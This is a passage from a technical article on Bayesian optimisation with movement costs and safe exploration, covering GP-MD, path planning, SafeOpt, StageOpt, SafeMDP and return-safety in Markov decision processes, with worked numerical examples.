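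Σₜ [ c(xₜ, zₜ) + d(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) ]

Here c is the unknown cost of taking action x in context z (for the turbine, the energy lost by not being at the best altitude), and d is the known cost of moving. The last action is now a state, because the cost of the next action depends on it. The agent still can't control the context.

Their algorithm, GP-MD, keeps a probability for every action. In each round it does the following:

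1. It computes a lower confidence bound on c for every action in the current context. For a cost, the lower bound is the optimistic one.
2. It shifts probability towards actions with low bounds, with a penalty for changing the probabilities too much. The calculation uses a tree in which nearby actions share a branch.
3. It picks the next action in a way that matches the new probabilities with as little movement as possible.

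An example with two altitudes shows what the last step achieves. Suppose the probabilities change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%. Drawing a new altitude at random from the new probabilities would make the turbine move 46% of the time. GP-MD would move it from the first altitude to the second with probability 1/7, and never from the second to the first. This also gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, but the turbine moves only 10% of the time.

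Ramesh and colleagues prove a regret bound against a weaker benchmark than usual. The benchmark is α times the cost of the best possible sequence, plus a constant, where α is of order (ln n)² for n actions. The average excess cost over this benchmark shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows. For 25 altitudes, (ln 25)² is about 10, before an unknown constant, so the bound could hold even if costs were ten times the optimum. The benchmark is this weak partly because the best possible sequence uses knowledge of all future contexts. The factor α comes from an earlier algorithm for the same problem with known costs, so having to learn c does not increase it.

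The experiments were much more encouraging than the guarantee. On random functions with 400 actions and 40 contexts, GP-MD had a lower total cost than Krause and Ong's contextual rule, which ignores movement, when movement mattered at least as much as c. The difference shrank as movement mattered less. In a simulation with real wind data, 25 altitudes and 960 hourly decisions, a turbine controlled by GP-MD also generated more energy than one controlled by the contextual rule or one that never moved. The detailed comparison gave generated energy four times its normal weight relative to the energy used for moving.

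The proof does not cover the version that produced these results. It requires repeated episodes with a reset between them, and confidence bounds that stay fixed within each episode. The experiments used one long episode and updated the bounds after every step, because this worked better.

### Path planning for robots

A flying robot with a sensor takes readings all along its path, so a planner should score the whole path and not just the destination. In *Sequential Bayesian Optimisation for Spatial-Temporal Monitoring*, Marchant, Ramos and Sanner (2014) treated this planning problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the full state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states.

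The function f is the hidden part of the state, and the Gaussian process is the robot's belief about it. Since the robot knows its own position s, this is essentially the recursion for Vₙ(D, s) from earlier.

Marchant and colleagues searched for good plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. In a later version by Morere, Marchant and Ramos (2017), in *Sequential Bayesian Optimisation as a POMDP for Environment Monitoring with UAVs*, each simulation works its way down the tree by choosing the branch i with the highest value of

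Rᵢ/nᵢ + κ √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the reward collected through that branch so far, nᵢ is the number of simulations that used it, n is the number that reached the fork, and κ sets how much to explore. This is again an upper-confidence-bound rule, applied to simulated branches. The robot then carries out the first move of the best plan, updates its model with the real readings, and searches again. Computing time grows with the number of simulations the user allows, rather than with the number of possible sequences.

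Morere and colleagues wanted an accurate map of a terrain rather than its highest point. Maps tend to be worst where the ground is steep, so they rewarded a path for passing over places where the predicted surface was steep or uncertain. They tested this on a simulated terrain with two pits, too far apart for the robot to get from one to the other in a single move. At each step the robot chose among five curved paths. The table gives the error of the final map after 50 steps, averaged over 50 trials:

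| Method | Moves planned ahead | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Random paths | none | 28.4 |
| 2014 method | 3 | 18.5 |
| New reward | 1 | 8.34 |
| New reward | 3 | 7.92 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the new reward. Planning three moves ahead instead of one reduced the error by only 5%, even on a terrain designed to make short-sighted planning fail, and it gave a worse score on a measure that accounts for the model's uncertainty. The comparison with the 2014 method is also a little unfair, because that method's reward did not target steep ground. Still, the approach was fast enough for a real quadcopter, which chose each path in under five seconds and mapped a three-by-three-metre indoor area, though the map blurred the sharp edges of objects.

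Later work returned to searching for a maximum. *A Survey of Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Robotic Environmental Monitoring* (2023) describes a 2019 POMDP algorithm that locates the highest values in an unknown environment and collects samples there.

### Which inputs could still be the best?

In their 2024 paper on transition constraints, Folch and colleagues plan over the whole horizon by choosing a goal that is much easier to calculate than Vₙ(D, s). They aim only to identify the best input by the end, not to collect high values along the way.

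Their method first lists the candidates, meaning the inputs that could still be the maximiser given the confidence bounds:

Z = { x : u(x) ≥ the highest l(x′) over all x′ }

Suppose the lower and upper bounds are 2 and 4 at position 1, 1 and 5 at position 100, and 0 and 1 at each of the 98 positions between. The highest lower bound is 2, and the positions between have upper bounds below that, so only the two ends remain candidates.

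The agent now has to find out which candidate is higher. Suppose x\* is the true maximiser and x is another candidate. Once there are enough data, the probability that the final model ranks x above x\* is at most about

exp( −(f(x\*) − f(x))² / (2 Var[f(x\*) − f(x)]) ),

where the variance is the model's remaining uncertainty about the difference. The agent can't change the gap in the numerator, but it can reduce the variance. Since it does not know which candidate is x\*, Folch and colleagues minimise the largest variance over all pairs of candidates:

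U = max over x, x′ in Z of Var[f(x) − f(x′)]

The variance of the difference between f(x) and f(x′) is σ²(x) + σ²(x′) − 2 Cov[f(x), f(x′)]. Two neighbouring candidates may have very uncertain values that rise and fall together, in which case more readings would do little to show which is higher. Folch and colleagues also tried minimising the largest variance of a single candidate. This usually worked about as well, but did very poorly on some functions, including the standard two-dimensional Branin test.

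For a fixed set of candidates, U depends only on where the agent measures, so the planner can calculate the benefit of a route without the simulated readings that look-ahead methods need.

### From routes to visit frequencies

There are still far too many routes to compare. With three possible moves per step (left, stay or right), 100 steps on the line allow up to 3¹⁰⁰ routes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But the order of the readings does not affect U, so the planner needs only the number of visits to each state.

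Let dₜ(x, a) be the probability that the agent is in state x at step t and takes action a. For 100 positions, three moves and 100 steps, that makes 30,000 numbers. They have to be non-negative, add up to 1 at each step, and satisfy

Σₐ dₜ(x′, a) = Σₓ,ₐ dₜ₋₁(x, a) · T(x′ | x, a),

where T(x′ | x, a) is the known probability that action a leads from x to x′. In words, the agent can be in a state only if it arrived there from somewhere. Any set of numbers that meets these conditions corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state x at step t with probability dₜ(x, a) / Σₐ′ dₜ(x, a′).

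To write U in terms of these frequencies, represent each input by a list of features Φ(x) such that k(x, x′) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′), at least approximately. If d(x, a) is the share of all M readings taken in state x with action a, then

Var[f(x) − f(x′)] = (1/M) · (Φ(x) − Φ(x′))ᵀ V(d)⁻¹ (Φ(x) − Φ(x′)),

with V(d) = Σ d(x, a) Φ(x)Φ(x)ᵀ / λ + I/M, summed over all states and actions.

The matrix V is linear in d, and vᵀV⁻¹v is convex in V. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex. Since the constraints on d are linear, the whole problem is convex, and any plan that small changes can't improve is the best plan overall.

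In the example of ten readings on a line, suppose the values at the two ends are uncorrelated, each with prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Taking all ten readings at one end leaves a variance of 1.02 for the difference between the two values. A split of nine and one leaves 0.23, and five and five leaves 0.10. The variance falls steadily as the split becomes more even, so the even split is the only minimum.

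Folch and colleagues solve the problem with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which turns it into a series of ordinary MDPs. At the current plan, it calculates how much a little extra time in each state would reduce U, and treats that amount as a reward. Dynamic programming then finds the policy with the highest total reward, and the algorithm mixes this policy into the plan. If x₁ and x₂ are the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart, the reward for measuring at x is proportional to

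(Cov[f(x₁), f(x)] − Cov[f(x₂), f(x)])².

Suppose the agent is at position 1 and has taken one reading there, which reduced the variance from 1 to 0.2. The reward per step is then 0.2² = 0.04 at position 1, 1 at position 100, and about zero in most of the space between. With 110 steps left, staying earns 4.4. Crossing earns almost nothing for 98 steps and then 1 on each of the last 12, for a total of about 12, so the agent crosses. With 90 steps left it would stay, because it couldn't reach position 100 in time. Dynamic programming finds the better choice by working backwards from the last step, and doubling the number of steps only doubles the computation.

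Optimising visit frequencies instead of routes relaxes the original problem, so the solution may not correspond to any single route. If a river splits in two, for example, the best frequencies might put half the visits on each branch. A boat can match that average over many trips, but on a single trip it has to pick one branch. The relaxation therefore works best when the agent can make many trips.

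### Replanning and feedback

The agent follows each plan for one step and then replans, choosing the future visits that best complement all the states visited so far. Four steps into the second ten-step episode, for instance, past visits make up 14/20 of the frequencies and the planner chooses the other 6/20. Within each plan, actions depend only on the current state and the step number, but replanning makes the agent's overall behaviour depend on its history.

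How much the agent can learn between plans depends on when readings arrive. With *instant* feedback, each reading arrives before the next move, so the agent updates the model and may rule out some candidates. With *episodic* feedback, all the readings arrive at the end of the episode. The agent still replans at every step, but its only new information is where it has been. A flow reactor whose product takes time to analyse falls between the two, because its readings arrive after a delay.

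Folch and colleagues' convergence result covers only the episodic case. They compare their planner with one that is given the true maximiser and only has to gather the evidence for it. The average gap in utility shrinks over time if the list of candidates shrinks fast enough. They conjecture a rate but do not prove it, so the result is weaker than the regret bounds for standard Bayesian optimisation.

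When the states are continuous, there is no finite table of frequencies to optimise, so Folch and colleagues plan a sequence of actions directly. They do this for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action. The optimisation problem is then no longer convex. In practice, they compare the shortest paths to the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart and choose the better path.

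### How well does it work?

Folch and colleagues ran three simulated applications, each with 100 states and 25 repetitions. In two of them, the baselines were a greedy rule that looks only at the next step and the same planner with expected improvement as the reward.

The first application was a flow reactor that makes the compound Knorr pyrazole. The agent controlled the ratio of the reactants and their time in the reactor, which could never decrease within an episode. The new method did best over ten episodes of ten steps. With instant feedback, it was ahead early on, but planning with expected improvement caught up by the end. The greedy rule did very poorly. The model's kernel included a simplified version of the reaction's chemistry, which helped the agent avoid poor regions.

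In the second, a boat again searched Lake Ypacarai, now with obstacles and a port where each 50-step trip had to start and finish. The new method found the worst contamination by the second trip in about half the runs, while planning with expected improvement struggled for the first few trips. When readings arrived instantly but with more noise, expected improvement did better at first but fell behind from the third trip.

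In the third application, tuning a free-electron laser, every move was allowed, but large changes made the measurements noisier. Moving one setting across its full range gave 21 times the noise variance of not moving. The new method did far better than standard Bayesian optimisation, but that baseline assumed the worst possible noise for every measurement. The experiment therefore shows that modelling the noise helps, but is weaker evidence for the value of planning. The model also used the same length scale as the simulator, an advantage it would not have with a real laser.

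Computing time was not a problem. On a 2015 laptop, each plan took about one second for the reactor (a 10-step horizon), three for the lake (50 steps) and 15 for the laser (100 steps). One round of Frank–Wolfe per plan worked as well as 10 or 25, probably because the agent follows each plan for only one step.

The results were closer on standard test functions with a limit on the size of each step. With instant feedback, a simpler method called LSR, which searches only a region around the current input, matched the new method on almost every function. With delayed feedback, the closest competitor was truncated SnAKe, a variant from *Practical Path-based Bayesian Optimization* (2023) that can handle hard step limits. Its final results were similar but varied more between runs. The simpler methods may therefore be enough when the only constraint is a limit on step size. The case for planning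 over visit frequencies is stronger when there are obstacles, one-way moves or a required end point.

In all three applications, the agent knew the transitions before it started. The lake's obstacles were on the map, and the reactor's operator knew which changes were possible. The only unknown function was f. The planner can remove a state from the graph if it is known to be dangerous, but it cannot learn an unknown safety function q as it goes. A route that is useful for comparing two candidates could pass through states where q is below h.

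## How does Bayesian optimisation keep its queries safe when any input can be tried?

The safety function q is unknown, but the learner can try any input at any time, so it has no route to plan. It only has to check that each input is safe before querying it. Constrained Bayesian optimisation skips this check because only its final answer has to satisfy q ≥ h.

One way to make the constrained method safe is to query only inputs that almost certainly satisfy the constraint. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tried this with expected improvement. To keep the chance of any violation below 10% over 100 queries, they allowed each query at most a 0.1% chance of violating the constraint. This made the search so conservative that it missed the optimum. Expected improvement does not account for whether querying an input would show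 that other inputs are safe, so it does little to steer the search towards queries that would enlarge the region it can use.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does give that credit. In SafeOpt's original version, one function is both the objective and the safety function, so q = f. For example, a patient's response to therapy should be as high as possible and must not fall below a minimum in any trial.

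SafeOpt needs a safe seed, confidence bounds l and u from a Gaussian process, and a Lipschitz constant L. This constant is a limit on how much q can change per unit of distance:

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Each round has four steps:

1. Add an input x′ to the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
2. List the possible maximisers, which are the safe inputs whose upper bound on f is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
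3. List the expanders. A safe input x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set, so that a good enough result at x would certify x′.
4. Query the maximiser or expander with the widest interval u − l, then update the model.

Whenever the bounds hold, the first step is sound because q(x′) ≥ q(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The first step uses the lower bound because a mistake there could cause harm, but the third can use the upper bound because a mistake would only waste a query.

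### An example with 14 settings

Suppose a machine has settings 0 to 13, and an operator types one in for each trial. The output f must never fall below h = 0, and the operator knows only that setting 0 is safe. The outputs of neighbouring settings differ by at most L = 0.5. The model has prior mean 0, prior variance 1, a length scale of four settings and noise variance 0.01, and the bounds use β = 2. The table shows the bounds after a reading of 1.5 at setting 0, and again after a reading of 1.8 at setting 2.

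| Setting | True output | Bounds after one reading | Bounds after two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.29 to 1.68 | 1.31 to 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.91 to 1.97 | 1.52 to 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.35 to 2.27 | 1.58 to 1.98 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.20 to 2.44 | 1.38 to 2.13 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.69 to 2.50 | 0.94 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −1.10 to 2.46 | 0.38 to 2.44 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −1.41 to 2.37 | −0.21 to 2.37 |

After the first reading, the lower bound at setting 0 is 1.29. The output can fall by at most 1 over two settings, so settings 1 and 2 must be safe. Over three settings it could fall by 1.5, so setting 3 might not be. All three safe settings are possible maximisers and expanders, and setting 2 has the widest interval, so SafeOpt queries it next.

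The reading of 1.8 raises the lower bound at setting 2 to 1.58, which also certifies settings 3, 4 and 5. The safe set has grown from one setting to six in two queries. Setting 5 now has the widest interval, and a query there returns 0.6.

This brings the upper bound at setting 5 down to 0.83. Setting 2 gives at least 1.58, so setting 5 can't be the best. But it is still an expander, because another reading might raise its lower bound from 0.43 to the 0.5 that SafeOpt needs to certify setting 6. Setting 5 also still has the widest interval of all the candidates, so SafeOpt measures it again.

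A simpler rule would query the certified setting with the highest upper bound. It would never return to setting 5, so it could miss any better settings beyond it. Sui and colleagues tested this rule, called Safe-UCB, on 100 random functions with 100 safe seeds for each. SafeOpt had lower regret on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes did not query poor inputs at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local peak. The two performed similarly on film ratings and on recorded data from spinal stimulation in rats. Both rarely chose unsafe inputs, while the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule soon chose them.

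### What SafeOpt guarantees

SafeOpt can only promise to do well within the region that it can certify from the seed. To define this region, suppose the learner can find out q at any safe input to within ε. One round of certification then enlarges a safe set S to

R(S) = S ∪ { x : q(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S }.

Repeating this until it adds nothing new gives the largest region certifiable from the seed. In the example, this region covers settings 0 to 6 if ε = 0.1, since 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. If ε = 0.2, it ends at setting 5.

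Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds an input whose value is within ε of the best in this region. The input it returns is the safe one with the highest lower bound on f. The number of queries t is sufficient once

t / (β²γ) ≥ C · (number of inputs in the region + 1) / ε²,

where γ is the information capacity for t queries, C depends on the noise, and the region is the one for ε = 0.

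The number of inputs appears in the bound because the proof divides the search into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, each query reduces the uncertainty about the expanders. Once that uncertainty falls below ε, either SafeOpt certifies at least one new input and the next stage begins, or it has already certified the whole region. The number of inputs therefore limits the number of stages.

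The original theorem uses the multiplier formula from Srinivas and colleagues, which gave about 470 in an earlier example. With that multiplier, the operator would need more than 2,000 readings at setting 0 to certify setting 1. With the newer formula from Chowdhury and Gopalan, which gave about 4.1, one reading would still be enough to certify settings 1 and 2.

### Why a better region can stay out of reach

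Suppose the output is −0.2 at setting 7, 0.1 at setting 8 and 2.4 at setting 13. Setting 13 is safe and beats the 1.8 at setting 2, but SafeOpt will not find it. Even if the operator knew that the output at setting 6 was exactly 0.2, the lower bound at setting 7 would be 0.2 − 0.5, which is below zero, so setting 7 would remain uncertified. The settings beyond 7 need an even larger margin because they are further away.

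More readings at settings 0 to 6 would not help the operator reach setting 13 safely, because the Lipschitz constant also allows a second machine that has the same outputs at those settings and an output of −0.2 at every higher one. Readings taken there from the two machines would differ only by noise. The operator therefore needs extra information, such as a second seed on the far side of the gap or a stronger assumption about q.

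### Certifying inputs without a Lipschitz constant

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls the Lipschitz constant L an additional safety-critical parameter that users typically don't know. If the operator had assumed L = 0.1, the first reading would have certified settings up to 12, including the unsafe setting 7. With L = 2, it would have certified nothing new. A norm bound B implies a Lipschitz constant (B/ℓ for the squared-exponential kernel), but this worst-case value is usually too large for the safe set to expand much.

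Many versions of SafeOpt, including the one in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause), leave out L and certify any input with l(x) ≥ h. In the example, this rule certifies the same settings after each of the first two readings. It can also adapt to the data, since the model may predict a gentle slope in one place and a steep one in another, while L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere.

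The definition of the certifiable region then has to change too, because it contains the Lipschitz constant L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines a new region using only the Gaussian process. LoSBO, an algorithm by Stenger and colleagues, instead relies on a known Lipschitz constant and does not need a norm bound.

### StageOpt: expand first, optimise later

StageOpt, from the 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues, first expands the safe set and then optimises within it, whereas SafeOpt mixes the two. In the first stage, it queries only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one. Once the expanders' uncertainty is small enough, or the first stage has used its allotted queries, it applies the upper-confidence-bound rule to f within the safe set.

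StageOpt allows q and f to be different functions, and it can handle several safety functions at once. SafeOpt chooses queries by comparing the widths of intervals, which makes little sense if q is a temperature and f is a gripping force. StageOpt never has to compare the two. A clinical trial could ask patients only about comfort in the first stage and measure benefit later.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a grid of 625 inputs, using 30 sets of functions, ten seeds for each set and 100 queries per run. The safe sets grew at similar rates for the first 40 queries. After that, StageOpt's safe set was at least as large as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good inputs sooner. The gap was small, though; with one safety function, both algorithms' best values were roughly between 2.05 and 2.15 from query 40 onwards. The safety functions were also only a tenth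 as large as f, the kind of mismatch in scale StageOpt was designed to handle.

A clinical test used StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal stimulation for a tetraplegic patient, over 564 trials in ten weeks. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices worked better than the physicians' best. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single patient, and StageOpt needed hundreds of trials, many more than most expensive experiments allow.

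### The cost of expansion, and regret bounds

SafeOpt's guarantee applies to the input it recommends at the end and doesn't limit the value lost along the way. In the example, each query at setting 5 gives 0.6, when setting 2 would have given 1.8. In a drug trial, the participants bear that loss. To keep cumulative regret low, an algorithm has to enlarge the safe set without querying poor inputs too often.

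Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved what they describe as the first regret bounds for this problem in which the average loss shrinks to zero. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, queries random inputs from the safe seed for T′ rounds. It then applies the upper-confidence-bound rule to all inputs with l(x) ≥ h. The regret over T rounds is at most of order

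T′ + β√(Tγ).

The first term comes from the random queries, and the second is the usual bound without a safety constraint. The benchmark is the best input anywhere that satisfies q ≥ h + ε, even if it lies on the far side of an unsafe gap. The proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

It does need a large and varied seed. If q is a quadratic function of one setting, three different safe inputs are enough, because the values of q there determine it everywhere. With a squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, the seed must contain on the order of (d + ln(T/ε))ᵈ inputs. Amani and colleagues ran their experiments with two dimensions, 500 rounds and ε = 0.01, which gives about 160 seed inputs, ignoring constant factors. The experiments had only 100 inputs in total, so the theory is of little use at that scale. The proof also assumes that f and q are random draws from known Gaussian processes.

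The experiments confirm that SGP-UCB's performance depends heavily on the size of the seed. It had lower regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt when the seed was large, but it did poorly when the seed was small. With a medium seed, StageOpt did well by comparison. A version of SGP-UCB that skipped the random queries had almost linear regret because its safe set never expanded properly.

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, replace the varied seed with an assumption about the shape of q. Each input consists of a safety variable s, such as the dose of one drug, and other settings x, such as the doses of other drugs. Safety must fall as s rises, and s = 0 must be safe for every x. (They write safety as an upper limit on toxicity, which has the opposite sign to q.)

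For each x, the safe doses then form a single interval starting at 0, so no safe dose lies above an unsafe one. This lets the algorithm, M-SafeOpt, compete with the best safe input overall. It also requires known values of L_f, the most that f can rise per unit of s, and L_q, the least that q falls per unit of s.

These rates let M-SafeOpt skip expansion that can't lead to a better value. Suppose it has certified doses up to 0.5 for some x, and the upper bound on q at 0.5 is 0.1 above h. If L_q = 0.5, no dose above 0.7 can be safe. If L_f = 2, the extra 0.2 of dose can add at most 0.4 to f. M-SafeOpt can skip higher doses for this x if the upper bound on f at 0.5, plus 0.4, is below a value already known to be achievable elsewhere.

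The resulting regret is at most of order

(1 + L_f/L_q) · (β_q√(Tγ_q) + β_f√(Tγ_f)),

where the subscripts mark the multiplier and information capacity for each function. If safety barely falls as the dose rises, L_q is small and the bound becomes weak, because M-SafeOpt can't tell how far the safe doses extend.

In a simulated two-drug trial and on a synthetic function, M-SafeOpt chose no unsafe inputs and its average regret shrank over time. A version of SafeOpt and a purely exploratory method kept sampling poor regions. But neither was designed to minimise regret, and both did well when Losalka and Scarlett compared only the best doses found for each x. Requiring s = 0 to be safe for every x amounts to a very large seed. This requirement is natural if s = 0 means giving no drug, but less so if the other drugs in x could be toxic by themselves.

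### What has changed in 2026

Recent papers keep the loop of certifying, querying and updating, but change where the bounds come from, how they define safety, and what data the learner starts with.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, need neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant. They draw many random functions from a model chosen by the user and adjust each one to fit the data. At every input, they use the lowest and highest values among these functions as l and u. The functions can have jumps, which standard Gaussian processes handle badly. With 100 inputs and two unknown functions, around 4,500 draws are needed by the basic formula for 99% confidence in bounds that hold with 90% probability.

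The algorithm tuned a real pendulum's controller over 20 trials without a safety violation. However, its guarantee assumes that the true function is a typical draw from the user's model, which may be hard to check. The stated probability applies to each round separately, whereas SafeOpt's δ covers the whole run.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider treatments that must not be much worse than standard care. The learner never observes how a patient on the new treatment would have done under standard care, so q contains an unknown quantity even after the trial. They estimate an upper limit Û for the missing outcome from earlier patients and use

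q(x) = outcome under x − Û + ω,

where ω is the acceptable loss and the threshold is h = 0. Their method also replaces the promise of no violations with a limit on how often they occur. If violations become too frequent, it widens the intervals by increasing β. A limit of 1% over 500 patients would permit five violations. That may be acceptable for a slightly smaller fall in blood pressure, but not for a fatal reaction.

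*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) partly addresses the separated-region problem. Its algorithm tunes mobile-phone antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. It starts the model with data from a similar antenna, ten points by default. In one simulated example, this produced three separate safe regions at the start, so the search was not confined to the region around a single seed. The certificates then depend on how well the antennas match, which the algorithm estimates from a different setting, such as beam width when tuning tilt.

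### The step that needs no state

In all of these methods, the learner directly evaluates the input it has chosen. The operator in the example can enter 5 straight after 2, without trying 3 or 4, and can go back to 0 afterwards. The learner therefore needs a certificate only for setting 5 before querying it.

Sui and colleagues restricted SafeOpt to problems where decisions cause no state transitions, and they attribute the algorithm's simplicity and strong guarantees to this restriction. The StageOpt trial relied on a similar assumption, that the patient's condition and response to stimulation would not improve over the ten weeks, although the therapy was intended to produce improvement.

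If the operator learned that setting 13 was safe, SafeOpt could query it immediately after setting 2. If the dial had to turn through every setting in between, the same query would take the machine through setting 7, where the output is below the threshold.

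## Why is a safe target not enough once the agent has to move?

The dial could not reach setting 13 without passing through an unsafe setting, but it could be turned back. Many systems can't reverse their moves, so an agent may reach a safe state safely and then have no safe way to leave it.

Suppose a small aeroplane, which can't stand still, moves between five states:

- A leads to B, and B leads back to A or on to C.
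- The only exit from C is D.
- D leads to A and to E.
- E leads to A.

The agent starts at A. Its lower confidence bounds certify A, B, C and E as safe, but not D. D may be safe, but the agent doesn't have the data to tell.

A stateless method such as SafeOpt accepts any certified state as a query, so it might choose C. The plane can fly safely from A to B to C, but from C it can only fly to D. If the method chooses E instead, the plane can return straight to A, but every path from A to E goes through D.

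Turchetta and colleagues (2016) require a state to be safe in itself, *reachable* by a safe path, and *returnable*, meaning that a safe path leads back. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, checks all three properties before the agent moves.

| State | Certified safe | Safe path from A | Safe path back to A | Agent may visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | already there | already there | yes |
| B | yes | direct | direct | yes |
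| C | yes | through B | none | no |
| D | no | through B and C | direct | no |
| E | yes | none | direct | no |

Only A and B are left. If the agent could certify D, it could visit all five states, because the routes it needs for C and E both pass through D. In the stateless setting, certifying D would add only D.

Certifying D is also harder for an agent that has to move. Suppose h = 0, q changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and D is one unit from C and two units from B. A reading at C would be the most useful, because a lower bound of 0.5 there would be enough to certify D, but the agent can't go to C. At B the lower bound would have to be 1.0, so if q is really 0.8 there, no number of readings at B can certify D.

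Even with D certified, travel uses much of the budget. The first reading at E takes four moves, and each further one takes a five-move loop, so ten readings at E take 49 moves. If the sensor takes one reading per move, 39 of the 49 readings are from other states. SafeMDP always sends the agent to the most uncertain expander, which Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge can mean long trips between measurements.

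### How a safe state can lead to a violation

If D is unsafe, C satisfies the constraint but every path from C violates it. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues call such a state *supercritical* in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), meaning that no policy starting there can guarantee that the system stays within its limits. The danger is easy to see in the five-state graph, but in a physical system it is often hidden in momentum or in a quantity that has started to grow.

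LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. For an object with a maximum deceleration of 1, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/2, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The state has to include speed as well as position, because a position that is safe at low speed can make a collision unavoidable at high speed.

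Hans and colleagues' simulated gas turbine shows how little warning the current value of q can give. The state consists of the fuel level F, which can change by at most 0.05 per step, and the strength H of a damaging vibration, or "humming". The next humming level is

Hₜ₊₁ = max(2Fₜ₊₁Hₜ, Fₜ₊₁/5),

so heavy humming grows whenever the fuel level is above 0.5. In the simulation, the reward is also the safety function:

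q = 4F² − ((H − F/5)/5)², with threshold h = −1.

Suppose two turbines both have F = 0.9, but one has H = 0.7 and the other has H = 1. Their values of q are almost identical, at 3.23 and 3.21, and far above the threshold. Both operators cut the fuel as fast as they can. In the first turbine, q falls to −0.83 after eight steps and then recovers. In the second, q reaches −1.65 after six steps, and no other sequence of fuel levels avoids a violation.

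To explore this system safely, Hans and colleagues used a backup policy, a controller that can bring the turbine back to a known safe region. The learner estimated the lowest reward it would receive if it took an action and then switched to the backup. Neither of their two test runs violated the constraint, and both produced enough data to learn good policies. One run used a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded steps. That policy was less effective, so the run explored a smaller area.

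An agent can also get trapped without violating anything. LaValle's example is a car that can't reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. It can stop and stay there unharmed, as the plane could at C if it were able to hover, but it won't explore any further.

Turchetta and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on a map of Martian terrain, where a rover could enter a crater but not climb out. One version checked the slope of each move but not whether the rover could return, and the rover soon got stuck. Another checked only that the rover could return according to a movement model that treated Mars as flat, so the rover crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

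### Keeping the way home open

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety entirely by the ability to return. Their agent has a belief over possible transition functions T and no separate safety function q.

Most exploration algorithms assume that the MDP is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A crashed robot helicopter can't recover, so Moldovan and Abbeel consider only policies that preserve, with a chosen probability, the ability to return.

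Suppose the operator recalls the agent at a random time K, when it is in state s_K. An exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

E[ Pr(π_r leads from s_K to the home state s₀) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The expectation averages over the agent's uncertainty about T, the random outcomes of its moves and the recall time. Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, although Moldovan and Abbeel use δ for the required probability of success. If the plane's operator thinks there is a 10% chance that D is a dead end, a recall at C has a 90% chance of success, which is too low if the operator requires 98% at every recall.

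A simpler definition, such as a list of safe states, isn't enough when moves have random outcomes. If each crossing of an icy bridge carries a 1% risk of falling, the probability of making 70 crossings without a fall is 0.49. Whether the bridge is safe enough therefore depends on how often the policy uses it.

The agent also needs to know how to get back, not just that a way back exists. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is final, the agent has only a 50% chance of returning. The definition therefore requires one return policy that works across the agent's whole belief.

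Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for the general problem. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by encoding 3SAT, a standard logic problem, as a route home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must be true. Each clause becomes a stage of the route with three possible crossings, and a crossing is open only if its condition is true. The agent can't treat the stages separately because the same variable can appear in several clauses. Finding out whether it has any chance of getting home therefore requires solving the 3SAT problem.

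### A cautious approximation

A tempting shortcut is to replace the belief with average transition probabilities. Suppose a rover is considering a drop into a hollow. The way out leads over a square it hasn't seen, which has five equally likely heights, one of them too high to climb. The true probability of return is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.8, and the rover can keep trying. Its probability of return v then satisfies

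v = 0.8 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 1. The averaged model treats the attempts as independent, but a square that is too high on the first attempt will still be too high on the tenth.

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model and subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

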